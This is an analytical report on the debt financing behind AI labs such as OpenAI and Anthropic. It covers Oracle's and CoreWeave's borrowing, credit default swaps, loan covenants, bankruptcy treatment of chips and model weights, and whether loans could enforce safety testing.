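### What the $100 billion included

| Borrowers | Amount | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave | at least $30 billion | Borrowed |
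| Blue Owl, Crusoe and other infrastructure companies | about $28 billion | Borrowed |
| Oracle and Vantage | $38 billion | In talks with banks |
| Total | about $96 billion | |

SoftBank is a Japanese investment group that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Oracle sells software and cloud computing, CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and Crusoe and Vantage build data centres. The banks still had 40% of the total left to lend, but the total left out debts with a looser link to OpenAI. CoreWeave, for example, had borrowed more than $10 billion to provide computing capacity to Microsoft, which may pass some of it on to OpenAI.

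Nobody seems to have published a comparable total since. Oracle sold another $10 billion of bonds in November 2026. That would bring the total to about $106 billion if the $38 billion loan went ahead, nobody repaid any debt and Oracle spent the new money on OpenAI's data centres. The real figure is probably higher, because this one excludes any other borrowing by the partners during the year. In 2025, KeyBanc analysts expected Oracle alone to need $100 billion of debt over four years for its OpenAI contracts.

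Estimates of what OpenAI has promised to pay also vary. In late 2025, press reports put its computing deals at $1.4 trillion over eight years. By July 2026, The Information had counted more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, according to Deutscher. The lower figure may leave out deals that OpenAI had announced but could still change.

### Oracle's contract and its landlords

Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Scott (2026). That averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026. The payments will probably start lower and rise as Oracle opens more data centres, but OpenAI cannot honour this one contract without growing a great deal or raising more money.

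Oracle rents some of the buildings from companies that have borrowed to build them. For OpenAI's first US data centre, in Abilene, Texas, Blue Owl and Crusoe set up a joint special-purpose vehicle that borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan. Oracle has a 17-year lease on the site, and its rent will repay the loan. If Oracle stops paying, JPMorgan can take the land and the data centre, but it has no claim on Blue Owl or Crusoe. Blue Owl borrowed another $18 billion, mostly from Japanese banks, for a site in New Mexico that Oracle is also leasing for OpenAI.

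If Oracle's lease at Abilene and a five-year contract with OpenAI began on the same day, Oracle would owe another 12 years of rent after the contract ended. OpenAI might well renew, but if it left, Oracle would have to find another customer for a building full of ageing chips. Long leases let the landlords borrow more cheaply, but here they leave Oracle with a risk that OpenAI was unwilling to accept.

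### Oracle's November share and bond sales

On November 2, 2026, Oracle priced a sale of $10 billion of new shares and $10 billion of bonds. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) gives the terms of the bonds:

| Amount | Interest rate | Due | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 billion | 7.000% | 2029 | $140 million |
| $1.75 billion | 7.450% | 2031 | $130 million |
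| $2.25 billion | 7.850% | 2033 | $177 million |
| $2.50 billion | 8.000% | 2037 | $200 million |
| $1.50 billion | 8.650% | 2046 | $130 million |

The average rate is almost 7.8%. Less than five months earlier, SpaceX had paid 5.35% on bonds due in 2031, 2.1 percentage points less than Oracle, although it was a first-time bond issuer with a loss-making AI business. Market rates may have moved in between, but such a large difference suggests investors saw Oracle as a much riskier borrower.

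Selling shares was also expensive for Oracle. It sold them at $116 each, 11.2% below their last closing price before the announcement, so it had to issue about 9.7 million more shares than it would have at the market price. The stock fell 3.5% before trading opened that day (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion*, 2026) but rose 6% the next day (Moadel, *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*, 2026).

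The relief may have come partly from Oracle's promise the week before to limit new capital-market financing to $20 billion for its fiscal years 2027 to 2030. This sale used all of it. The limit does not cover refinancing, and it does not seem to cover loans from suppliers or the debts of Oracle's landlords, so borrowing that depends on Oracle could keep growing. Oracle had also raised $20 billion by selling shares earlier in the fiscal year, so equity made up three quarters of the $40 billion raised in these sales. The equity made Oracle safer for its lenders at its shareholders' expense.

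### What "fully funded" means

On November 20, Oracle said that it had all the money it needed to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, and that any press report to the contrary would be wrong. It said the funding included supplier loans that were already in place. Oracle was still talking to suppliers about more loans, but described those talks as optional. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) quotes the full statement.

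Oracle's statement is about whether Oracle can pay to build what it promised, not whether OpenAI can pay for it. Oracle expects its free cash flow, the cash left after running and expanding the business, to turn positive in the first half of 2028, and is aiming for more than $30 billion in the fiscal year that ends in May 2029. If OpenAI were due to pay Oracle $60 billion that year and paid only half, the shortfall would wipe out that $30 billion unless Oracle could cut its costs or sell the capacity to someone else.

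### How worried Oracle's lenders became

The price of a credit default swap gives a daily measure of how risky investors think a borrower is. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so insuring $10 million of debt at 200 basis points costs $200,000 a year.

On July 20, 2026, the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years reached 203 basis points, the highest since records began in 2008, according to 财联社. S&P had just cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, because of its spending on AI. Moody's rated it one step higher, at Baa2, but with a negative outlook. 财联社 also reported that half of Oracle's future revenue depended on OpenAI, and that Goldman Sachs traders saw signs of panic among investors who lend to AI companies.

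In early October, it emerged that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion lower than people had believed, and AI shares fell (Euronews, *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?*, 2026). A week later, investors were buying insurance against defaults by Oracle and CoreWeave (DiMauro, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, 2026). At the start of December, the press reported that OpenAI was missing its own fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%.

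On December 4, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt hit a record of almost 385 basis points, and its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. If those were the bonds Oracle had sold at 7.45% a month earlier, their buyers had a paper loss of about 4%. Oracle's shares fell more than 9%, to below $100, and had lost half their value since January, according to 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026).

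If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, a fee of 385 basis points for insurance on Oracle's debt covers a default risk of about 6.4% a year, or 28% over five years. The same calculation for July gives 16% over five years. Investors' real estimates were probably lower, since the sellers of insurance want a profit. Investors who worry about OpenAI may also push up the price by buying insurance on Oracle, because OpenAI has no publicly traded bonds or shares.

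Still, the yield on Oracle's bonds had nearly reached the 8.5% that junior lenders accepted in June on Anthropic's chip lease, which KBRA rated below investment grade. S&P still rated Oracle BBB− on December 4. One more cut would make Oracle's bonds junk, and some investors might have to sell them. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote in July that a fall to junk was not imminent, and that in the longer run it would depend on how well Oracle builds its data centres and makes money from them. She added that Oracle could still sell shares, which it has since done, or ask customers to pay early.

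### SoftBank's loan against its OpenAI shares

In 2025, SoftBank took out an $8.5 billion bridge loan from banks to fund its investment in OpenAI. OpenAI received the money as equity, which has no repayment date, but SoftBank had to repay the banks.

In spring 2026, SoftBank asked banks for a further $10 billion as a margin loan (a loan secured on shares), with its OpenAI shares as collateral. Margin loans are fairly safe for banks when the shares trade publicly, because the bank can check the price every day, ask for more collateral if it falls, and sell the shares if the borrower does not provide any. OpenAI's shares were unlisted, so the banks could not easily do any of this. SoftBank cut its request to as little as $6 billion in May, but even the smaller loan stalled, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026).

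By July SoftBank was asking for $10 billion again, this time offering to guarantee the loan itself. If the pledged shares were worth only $6 billion, SoftBank would owe the other $4 billion, which the banks would otherwise lose. But the guarantee would be worth least when the banks most needed it, because a collapse in OpenAI's value would hurt SoftBank badly. It is unclear whether the banks accepted.

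The banks had these doubts only weeks after OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. But nobody could tell them what they needed to know, which was how much they could sell the shares for in a bad year.

### How the debts depend on OpenAI

At Abilene, JPMorgan needs the SPV to pay interest, the SPV needs rent from Oracle, and Oracle needs OpenAI to buy the computing power. OpenAI in turn needs money from customers or new investors.

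If OpenAI paid late, Oracle could keep paying rent from its software business, and JPMorgan might lose nothing. The bank is at risk only if OpenAI's troubles are big enough that Oracle can't pay the rent. That is why the price of insuring Oracle's debt matters so much to lenders who have never lent to Oracle itself. A partner with few other sources of cash would give its lenders less protection. CoreWeave is closer to that position, and it had to ask its lenders to change some of its covenants.

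### OpenAI's November share sale

Since OpenAI's revenue does not yet cover its costs, its partners' lenders also depend on its ability to sell shares. OpenAI sought new funding in the autumn of 2026. It had reportedly lowered its target for the round, although the original figure is unconfirmed. It received the first $11 billion on November 6, and Deutscher reports that up to $9 billion more could follow.

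At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50% higher than in March, OpenAI could raise the full $20 billion by giving up about 1.6% of the company. Even at half that valuation, it would give up only 3.2%. OpenAI could therefore survive a large fall in its share price as long as investors were willing to buy at some price.

The amount is less reassuring, because $11 billion was less than a tenth of what OpenAI raised in March and would pay for only about two months of the Oracle contract at the average rate. OpenAI may not have wanted more, since it plans to go public in 2027 and probably had cash left from March. But investors also committed this money before the press reported that OpenAI was missing its fourth-quarter goal. According to Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), which quotes The Guardian, the company had struggled to increase sales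 since September. The remaining $9 billion, and then the IPO, will be harder tests of investors' confidence in OpenAI.

### Which way the influence runs

Most of these lenders have no contract with OpenAI, so they cannot inspect its accounts, declare it in default or require it to keep a minimum cash balance. JPMorgan is an exception because it is also one of the banks that provide OpenAI's credit line, but that line gives it little influence while OpenAI has other money. Oracle has a contract with OpenAI and can presumably stop supplying computing power if OpenAI does not pay, though the terms are private.

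OpenAI's size may give it influence over its partners. Suppose it owes Oracle $60 billion a year, cannot afford it and offers $45 billion. If other customers would pay only $35 billion for the same data centres, Oracle loses less by accepting than by cutting OpenAI off. Oracle's lenders would probably also want it to accept, since they need Oracle to have the cash to repay them. If other customers would pay $55 billion, Oracle should refuse and replace OpenAI.

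Computing power was scarce in late 2026, which strengthened Oracle's position. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, a rate of $20 billion a year. But Oracle would need three new customers of that size to replace OpenAI, and they would have to want data centres where Oracle has them. In an industry-wide slump, Oracle would find almost no other customers. OpenAI would therefore have the most influence over Oracle when OpenAI itself was close to failing.

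The partners' lenders can still affect OpenAI indirectly. If they charge Oracle two percentage points more on $50 billion of debt, the next data centres cost $1 billion a year more to finance, and Oracle will try to recover some of that from OpenAI in the next contract. If they refuse to lend, OpenAI gets its computing power late or has to find another supplier.

Oracle also expects some customers to provide their own hardware or pay in advance, which reduces the amount it must borrow. It is unclear whether OpenAI is one of them. If it is, nervous lenders have already shifted part of the cost back to OpenAI, which will need the cash sooner.

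These arrangements increase OpenAI's need for revenue without giving lenders a say over any particular model. Releasing new models is one way to bring in that revenue. Deutscher reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

If enough lenders depend on one company, the government may feel it cannot let that company fail. On January 28, 2026, US Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask when the company would seek or accept government financial support. Warren (2026) argued that OpenAI was laying the groundwork for taxpayers to cover its losses while its executives and shareholders kept the profits.

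In March 2025 OpenAI suggested that the US government offer tax credits and loans to companies that build AI infrastructure. In October it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for US manufacturing, including power grid equipment.

On November 5, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance data-centre chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." The next day, after a public outcry, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no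 federal bailout of AI.

Warren was not satisfied, because Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not for the industry as a whole. OpenAI would benefit greatly from an industry-wide programme even if the programme did not name it. If a guarantee let OpenAI's partners borrow $100 billion at 4.5% instead of the 7.8% that Oracle paid in November, they would save $3.3 billion a year, and some of that would probably reach OpenAI through lower prices. In a default, taxpayers would have to pay, as Broadcom has promised to do in its deals for Anthropic, but they would not earn a supplier's profit in return. Lenders would also have less reason to check whether OpenAI could afford what it had promised.

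Some of OpenAI's requests are defensible. A factory for grid equipment has many possible customers and would still be useful if OpenAI went bankrupt, so guaranteeing the factory's loans would be very different from a bailout. This argument is weaker for chips in a data centre built for one lab.

Warren also estimated that OpenAI's commitments exceeded its expected revenue by up to $300 billion. She assumed it would earn $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, or $1.1 trillion in total, and subtracted this from the $1.4 trillion of commitments. The estimate is rough because it leaves out revenue before 2028 and any growth after 2030, which overstates the gap, and ignores salaries and all other costs, which understates it. Judging by its annualized revenue of $50 billion in September, OpenAI has since done better than the $30 billion forecast for 2026 that she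 cited.

Bond investors were paying 3.85% a year to insure Oracle's debt in December 2026, so they apparently did not expect a government rescue that would protect Oracle's lenders.

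## What covenants and defaults let creditors do

When a borrower breaks a covenant, its lenders can often demand all their money back, but they rarely do. They usually overlook the breach in return for a fee, a higher interest rate or tighter limits on spending. Borrowers accept those terms because the lenders could otherwise demand repayment.

### From a breach to bankruptcy

Suppose a lab has an unsecured $5 billion credit line, has drawn $3 billion of it, and has promised to hold at least $2 billion in cash at the end of each quarter. On March 31 it holds $1.7 billion. With each set of accounts, borrowers normally send their banks a certificate showing whether they kept such promises, so the banks would find out within about six weeks.

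How long a borrower has to fix a breach depends on which promise it broke. Contracts vary, but these periods are typical:

| Breach | Time to fix it |
|---|---|
| Missed repayment of principal | None |
| Missed interest | A few business days on a loan, 30 days on a bond |
| Failed financial test | None, unless the contract allows an equity cure |
| Late accounts and many other broken promises | About 30 days |
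| Bankruptcy filing | None, and the whole debt usually falls due automatically |

An equity cure lets shareholders repair a failed test by adding money within a few weeks. Here it would take $300 million.

The lab cannot draw the remaining $2 billion until it fixes the breach or the banks waive it. The banks can often charge two percentage points of extra interest, or $60 million a year on the $3 billion. If a majority of them vote to accelerate the loan, the lab owes the $3 billion at once but has only $1.7 billion. Cross-default clauses may then let its other lenders demand repayment too.

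A bank that has lent to a lab can also usually take money the lab keeps in an account there, so a lab that expects trouble has a reason to move its cash to a bank that hasn't lent to it. To recover anything more, an unsecured lender has to sue. A secured lender can seize its collateral without going to court if it can do so peacefully, and must then sell it in a commercially reasonable way. The lab can halt all of this, at least temporarily, by filing for bankruptcy.

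### Why lenders usually renegotiate

In this example, the banks would probably sell the lab a waiver. A fee of 0.25% of the line would cost it $12.5 million, and an extra percentage point of margin would cost $30 million a year. The banks might also ask for collateral, monthly accounts or a cap on new chip orders.

They have good reason to be patient. Suppose accelerating the loan would bankrupt the lab and get the banks 40 cents on the dollar. If they wait, they will recover everything if the lab survives, and 30 cents if it does not, because it will have spent more of its cash. If p is the chance that it survives, waiting is better when

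p + 0.3(1 − p) > 0.4

which is true whenever p is above about 14%.

Lenders with a claim on chips may be less patient. If the chips would sell for 95 cents per dollar of debt today and lose 30% of their value in a year, lenders who wait and then have to sell will get about 67 cents. Waiting is better only if the lab's chance of survival is above 85%. The threshold is lower if the lab keeps paying rent, since that reduces the debt. Junior lenders, who might get nothing from an immediate sale, would want to wait even if the lab's chances were poor.

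Renegotiation is also routine for healthy companies. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, studied 1,000 US credit agreements and found that borrowers and lenders renegotiated more than 90% of the long-term ones before maturity, mostly without a default.

### What companies do after a breach

Companies in trouble cut spending anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of a cut is due to their lenders. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) addresses this by studying companies close to a covenant's limit. If a loan requires current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities, a company at 1.19 is hardly weaker than one at 1.21, but only the lenders to the company at 1.19 can demand repayment.

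In the study, investment fell after a breach by about 1% of the company's capital per quarter, or about 13% of what it had been investing. A company that had been spending $100 million a quarter on buildings and equipment would cut this to about $87 million. The fall was concentrated in companies where lenders had more reason to worry about how managers used the money. This is good evidence that the breach itself caused the cuts, at least for companies near the limit. The evidence is weaker for companies that miss a test by a wide margin.

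*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) covers the filings of all US non-financial public companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, 10% to 20% of them reported breaking a financial covenant. Acquisitions, capital spending, debt and shareholder payouts then fell at those companies, and more of their chief executives left. Lenders normally have no vote on who runs a company, so they probably used informal pressure, for example by being more patient with a new chief executive than with the old one.

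Profits and share prices improved on average after companies breached a covenant. Some of the improvement may be ordinary recovery from a bad year, although the study tried to allow for this by comparing these companies with similar ones that had not breached. If lenders did cause the improvement, they did so by stopping managers from wasting money, and shareholders gained as well.

Gu, Mao and Tian (2017), in *Banks' Interventions and Firms' Innovation*, found that companies also produced fewer patents after breaching a covenant, but the quality of those patents did not fall. Most of the reduction was in work outside the company's main business. A lab's lenders might therefore want it to drop research that is unlikely to lead to a product.

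Applying these numbers to labs is risky for two reasons. Much of a lab's spending is rent it has already promised to pay, so a 13% cut would have to come mostly from the rest of its budget. Breaches have also become less common. Griffin, Nini and Smith found in *Losing Control?* that the share of US public companies reporting one fell by roughly 70% in the two decades after 1997.

### Known covenants at AI borrowers

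SpaceX has published more about its loan terms than the other labs have. Its debt limit rises temporarily from 3.75 to 4.25 times EBITDA after a large acquisition, defined in the bridge loan as at least $1 billion. Based on 2025 adjusted EBITDA of $6.6 billion, that would raise its permitted debt, net of cash, from $24.7 billion to $28.0 billion. SpaceX also reports that its credit agreements restrict dividends, although it does not plan to pay any.

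| Borrower | Financial test | Other known terms |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, $5 billion credit line | Debt of at most 3.75 times EBITDA | Limits on dividends and subsidiaries' debt |
| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion loan of July 2025 | Minimum cash, and later a debt-service test | Repayment comes first from one customer's payments |
| CoreWeave, $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 | Cash flow of at least 1.35 times debt payments | Parent guarantee, and nearly all of the borrowing unit's assets as collateral |
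| Anthropic, credit line | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, credit line | Unconfirmed | Unsecured |

SpaceX calls its default triggers "customary" without listing them. The chip company Analog Devices gives a typical list for its credit line: missed payments, breaches of certain covenants, cross-default, insolvency, certain pension failures and a change of control. The credit line also limits mergers and liens.

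The strongest borrowers can avoid financial tests. AMD's unsecured credit line appears to have none, and its commitment fee is only 0.03% to 0.05%. Anthropic has a weaker credit rating than AMD but has so much cash that banks competing to work on its IPO may not have insisted on strict terms.

If Anthropic's credit agreement has a financial test, it is more likely to concern cash or revenue than earnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. On revenue of $16.8 billion, that is a profit of about $1.8 billion, but the company's unadjusted result was a loss of $567 million. Anthropic could therefore pass or fail an earnings test depending on which costs the contract let it exclude. If the test instead required at least $10 billion in cash, for example, Anthropic would have exceeded the minimum by more than $120 billion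 in June 2026.

Broadcom's notes have a "Breach Period", but Rijo does not report that breaking a promise about AI safety would start one.

### How CoreWeave renegotiated its OpenAI loan

CoreWeave borrows through delayed draw term loans, which it draws in stages as it buys equipment for particular customers. In July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a long-term contract with OpenAI (Chowdhry 2025, *CoreWeave*). Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG led the deal.

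One of its covenants was a debt-service coverage ratio:

cash available to repay debt ÷ interest and principal due

At a ratio of 1.35, CoreWeave has $135 million for every $100 million it must pay. If the OpenAI equipment earns $1 billion in a full year, after running costs, and the loan requires $700 million of payments, the ratio is 1.43. If a late data centre keeps the equipment idle for half the year, the ratio drops to 0.71, even though OpenAI is willing and able to pay.

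CoreWeave faced this kind of problem in November 2025, when it told investors that an outside developer had fallen behind on a data centre, which would delay some of CoreWeave's revenue. On December 31, before CoreWeave could fail the loan's financial tests, the lenders agreed to change the terms. Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* reports that they reduced the minimum cash requirement to $100 million for payment dates in March and April 2026. They also postponed the first debt-service test to October 31, 2027, more than two years after the original agreement.

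It is unclear what the lenders got in return. CoreWeave said the changes matched the loan to the new delivery schedule, and its shares rose more than 5% in early trading after the news. The lenders had little to gain from enforcing the original terms, because they would have had to sell chips that were not yet earning anything and would have lost the OpenAI payments meant to repay them.

Lenders would probably be stricter if the customer were the problem. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, an analysis of the company's filed contracts, notes that this loan names OpenAI in its "cash trap", which keeps spare cash in an account the lenders control instead of letting it go to the parent company. The exact trigger is unconfirmed, but if it depends on OpenAI's finances, financial trouble at OpenAI could cut off cash to CoreWeave before anyone missed a payment.

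The same analysis describes another CoreWeave loan under which lenders advance 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another. Press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively. If the percentages apply to equipment costs, CoreWeave has to raise $250 million elsewhere for every $1 billion of equipment for OpenAI, compared with $100 million for Microsoft. It therefore has a reason to charge OpenAI more, ask it to pay in advance or prefer other customers, even though the lenders have no contract with OpenAI.

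CoreWeave will depend on loans like these for a while. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief said in November 2026 that it did not intend to issue more unsecured parent-company debt through 2027 at current yields. The company also expected to collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. At least one of its loans keeps the same repayment schedule even if the customer contract behind the loan weakens.

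CoreWeave's loan of August 2026 could lead to a harder negotiation. The loan lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it last three years on average (CoreWeave, 2026). The company sees this as a sign that lenders are confident in long-term demand for chips. But if customers do not renew, CoreWeave could fail the 1.35 test while it still owes much of the debt. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that the test starts by the end of 2026 and that both Moody's and Fitch rated the loan below investment grade. Because the parent company guaranteed the loan, the lenders could also seek repayment from the rest of CoreWeave.

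### Could a change in who controls a lab cause a default?

Banks lend to a company partly because of who runs it, so most large credit agreements let them demand repayment after a change of control. Under a common definition, control changes when a person or group acquires more than a set share of the votes, often 35% or 50%. Some contracts name particular owners who must stay in control. Others count replacing most directors within a year or two as a change of control, unless the old directors approved the new ones.

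At Anthropic, the co-founders' company is due to receive 50.1% of the votes immediately before the IPO is completed. That could count as a change of control under a simple voting test, but the banks knew about the IPO and have presumably agreed to an exception.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and notes that together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Once enough founders have left, the trust would be in charge. That would be a big change in practice, but it might not breach a voting test. If the founders' special votes disappeared and the largest remaining shareholder had 15% of the ordinary votes, its share of the total would rise from about 7.5% to 15%, still far below a 35% threshold. Appointing new trustees would not change anyone's share of the votes.

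A test based on directors would threaten the trust more. If the trust replaced most of the board in a dispute over safety and the old directors refused to approve their successors, the banks could cancel the credit line. Anthropic could do without the credit line in late 2026, but if the company were short of cash, the trustees might hesitate to use their main power.

Courts have limited this kind of clause. In 2013, the board of SandRidge, an oil and gas company, warned shareholders that electing rival directors could force the company to offer to buy back $4.3 billion of bonds. The board could have prevented this by approving the rivals, and a Delaware court held that it had to do so unless the rivals posed a serious threat to the company or its creditors. Many lenders have since left the directors test out of new agreements.

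A change in OpenAI's board shows how such a test might work at a lab. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, and within days most of the directors had agreed to leave as part of a deal to bring him back. OpenAI did not yet have its bank credit line, but if it had, and the contract had included a directors test, the outgoing directors could have avoided a default by approving their replacements.

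Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint the board of the company that runs the business. If the foundation lost that power and no other owner gained control, a change-of-control clause based on voting power might not apply, but one that named the foundation would. It is unclear whether OpenAI's banks have a clause that names the foundation. They lent to the company a year before the restructuring, and there is no public sign that the restructuring caused a default.

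### What bankruptcy would do to chips and model weights

In a US reorganization, managers usually stay in charge under court supervision. The bankruptcy filing immediately stops most creditors from collecting debts or seizing property, so an SPV could not simply remove its racks from a data centre. Lessors generally cannot cancel a lease just because the lessee has gone bankrupt, even if the contract says they can.

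After 60 days, the lab normally has to start paying equipment rent as it falls due. If it returns the racks, the cap on landlords' claims described earlier does not apply to the SPV's claim for the remaining rent. That claim is usually unsecured, however, so the SPV may collect only a fraction of it. In Broadcom's deals for Anthropic, the senior lenders would turn to Broadcom for much of the shortfall.

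The lab might also argue that a lease was really a loan, for example because it could buy the chips for almost nothing at the end. If the court agreed, the lab would own the chips. If it still owed $20 billion and the chips were worth $12 billion, the lenders would have a secured claim for $12 billion and an unsecured claim for $8 billion. The lab could keep the chips while repaying the $12 billion over time, and the lenders could no longer insist on the full rent or the return of the chips.

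AI labs don't lease their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A bank that lends without collateral has no special claim on the weights, but a loan secured on all of a company's assets would normally cover them. It is unclear whether the collateral for xAI's old bonds included them.

Seizing a lab's model weights would be less useful to a lender than seizing a building. To use the weights, the lender would need a working copy, suitable chips and engineers who understood the model. The weights would also lose value quickly as competitors released better models. Lenders would probably rather sell the whole business to another lab, or give the business enough money to keep serving customers until someone bought it.

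A lender that provides this new money often has more influence than any covenant gave earlier lenders. It can require a weekly budget and set deadlines for selling the company. If the loan paid only for serving existing models and preparing a sale, the lab would have to stop most of its research.

A bankruptcy sale could also transfer a powerful model to a new owner. The court mainly looks for the best price for creditors, and the buyer would not automatically be bound by the lab's voluntary safety promises. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a partial precedent. The court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' genetic data. US bankruptcy law provides for such an official to protect personal data, but it has no equivalent for dangerous AI capabilities. Export controls and reviews of foreign investment could still block some buyers.

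### Why lenders avoid running a company

Lenders who take too much control of a borrower can end up owing it damages. The clothing company Farah's loan agreement made certain changes of chief executive a default. The lenders warned that they might use the clause if William Farah, a former chief executive, got his job back. In 1984 a Texas appeals court upheld an award of almost $19 million to the company, after finding that the lenders had misrepresented their intentions and interfered in its management.

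Refusing to lend can be risky too. In *K.M.C. v. Irving Trust* (1985), a US appeals court upheld a $7.5 million jury award to a grocery company that collapsed after its bank abruptly refused to advance it $800,000 under an existing credit line. Courts have since been more willing to let banks enforce the exact terms of their contracts, but the case is still a reason for lenders to give notice before they cut off a borrower's credit.

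If a lender uses its control over a borrower to help itself at the expense of other creditors, a bankruptcy court can put the lender's claim behind theirs. A controlling lender may also have to pay the borrower's debts. In 1981 the Minnesota Supreme Court held the agricultural company Cargill responsible for what a grain business owed to farmers, because Cargill had financed the business and become closely involved in running it.

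Banks therefore prefer to set limits and leave the decisions to managers. For instance, they might grant a waiver only if the borrower hires a turnaround adviser, but let it choose from several names. A bank that ordered a lab to release a particular model would take a much bigger risk, especially if the model later harmed someone. The bank could achieve nearly the same result by requiring $3 billion of revenue by June and letting the lab decide how to earn it.

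### Could a loan require safety measures?

A loan contract could require a lab to follow its published safety policy, let outside experts test its models before release, or report serious incidents to its lenders. Many loans already require borrowers to obey the law and keep adequate insurance. A lender that wrote a safety term into the original contract would run less legal risk than one that gave the lab orders later.

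The remedy would be harder to design. If a lab released a model two weeks before its testers finished, demanding immediate repayment of $5 billion would be so severe a penalty that the banks would probably never use it. They could instead refuse new loans until the lab completed the tests, or require an independent audit at the lab's expense. But refusing new loans would matter little to a lab with plenty of cash, and a duty to report incidents might discourage staff from looking for them.

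Loans for mines, dams and power plants offer a precedent for AI safety covenants. Banks that follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social standards, use the loan contract to require borrowers on large projects to carry out an agreed plan to limit harm. If the borrower falls behind, the banks are supposed to help it comply before they use harsher remedies. This works best when an inspector can visit the site and check that the borrower is following the plan. An AI safety covenant would need testers with access to unreleased models and enough expertise to judge them.

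Sustainability-linked loans instead adjust the interest rate depending on whether the borrower meets targets, such as lower carbon emissions. The borrower can spend the money on whatever it likes. The adjustment on a bank loan is often no more than 0.05 percentage points. If Anthropic fully drew a $15 billion credit line with that adjustment, missing a safety target would cost it $7.5 million a year. It earned about that much revenue every hour in the third quarter of 2026, so delaying a valuable model by even a day would usually cost it more.

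Research on these loans is discouraging. Du, Harford and Shin found in *Who Benefits from Sustainability-Linked Loans?* that borrowers tended to have good environmental and social ratings before signing, and that these did not improve afterwards. Kim, Kumar, Lee and Oh found in *ESG Lending* that ratings got worse after borrowing when companies disclosed little about their loans' targets. Ratings are a crude measure of conduct, and these companies might have behaved differently without the loans. But a large effect from small changes in interest would probably have shown up.

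Larger penalties may work better. Sustainability-linked bonds often add 0.25 percentage points to the interest rate if the issuer misses its target, and the Italian energy company Enel had to pay more interest on some of its bonds after missing its 2023 emissions target. An extra 0.25 points on $15 billion of debt would be $37.5 million a year, or about five hours of Anthropic's revenue. A penalty would have to be many times larger to matter to a lab of that size, and few labs would agree to one while banks were competing to lend without it.

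None of the known terms of loans to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, SpaceX or CoreWeave ties the interest rate, access to funds or the conditions for default to AI safety. The full agreements could contain such a term, but a lab that had accepted one would have good reason to advertise it. Lenders to data centres, however, have included environmental targets in loans for years. In 2020, for example, the data-centre company Aligned took out a $1 billion sustainability-linked loan with a renewable energy target.

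## How debt could change decisions about releases and safety

Lenders can affect how carefully a lab tests its models even if they never mention safety. Debt changes who bears the loss if a release goes badly, and repaying it uses cash the lab would need if it held a model back. But lenders also have reasons to want a careful borrower, and shareholders put pressure even on labs that have no debt.

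### Why shareholders might skip the tests

Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared running a heavily indebted company to playing poker with borrowed money, where the player keeps most of the winnings and the lender bears most of the losses.

Suppose a lab owes $80 billion. If it finishes testing a new model before releasing it, the lab will be worth $100 billion. If it skips the tests, it will be worth either $150 billion, because it beats its competitors to market, or $30 billion, because the model fails badly and customers leave. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the lab's average value if it skips the tests is $90 billion, which makes skipping them a bad decision for the company as a whole.

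The untested release is a good decision for the shareholders, however. A tested release leaves them with $20 billion, while an untested one leaves them with either $70 billion or nothing, an average of $35 billion. The lenders' average falls from $80 billion to $55 billion. The next table shows how this depends on the amount of debt, with all figures in billions of dollars.

| Debt | Shareholders, tested | Shareholders, untested (average) | Lenders, tested | Lenders, untested (average) |
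|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
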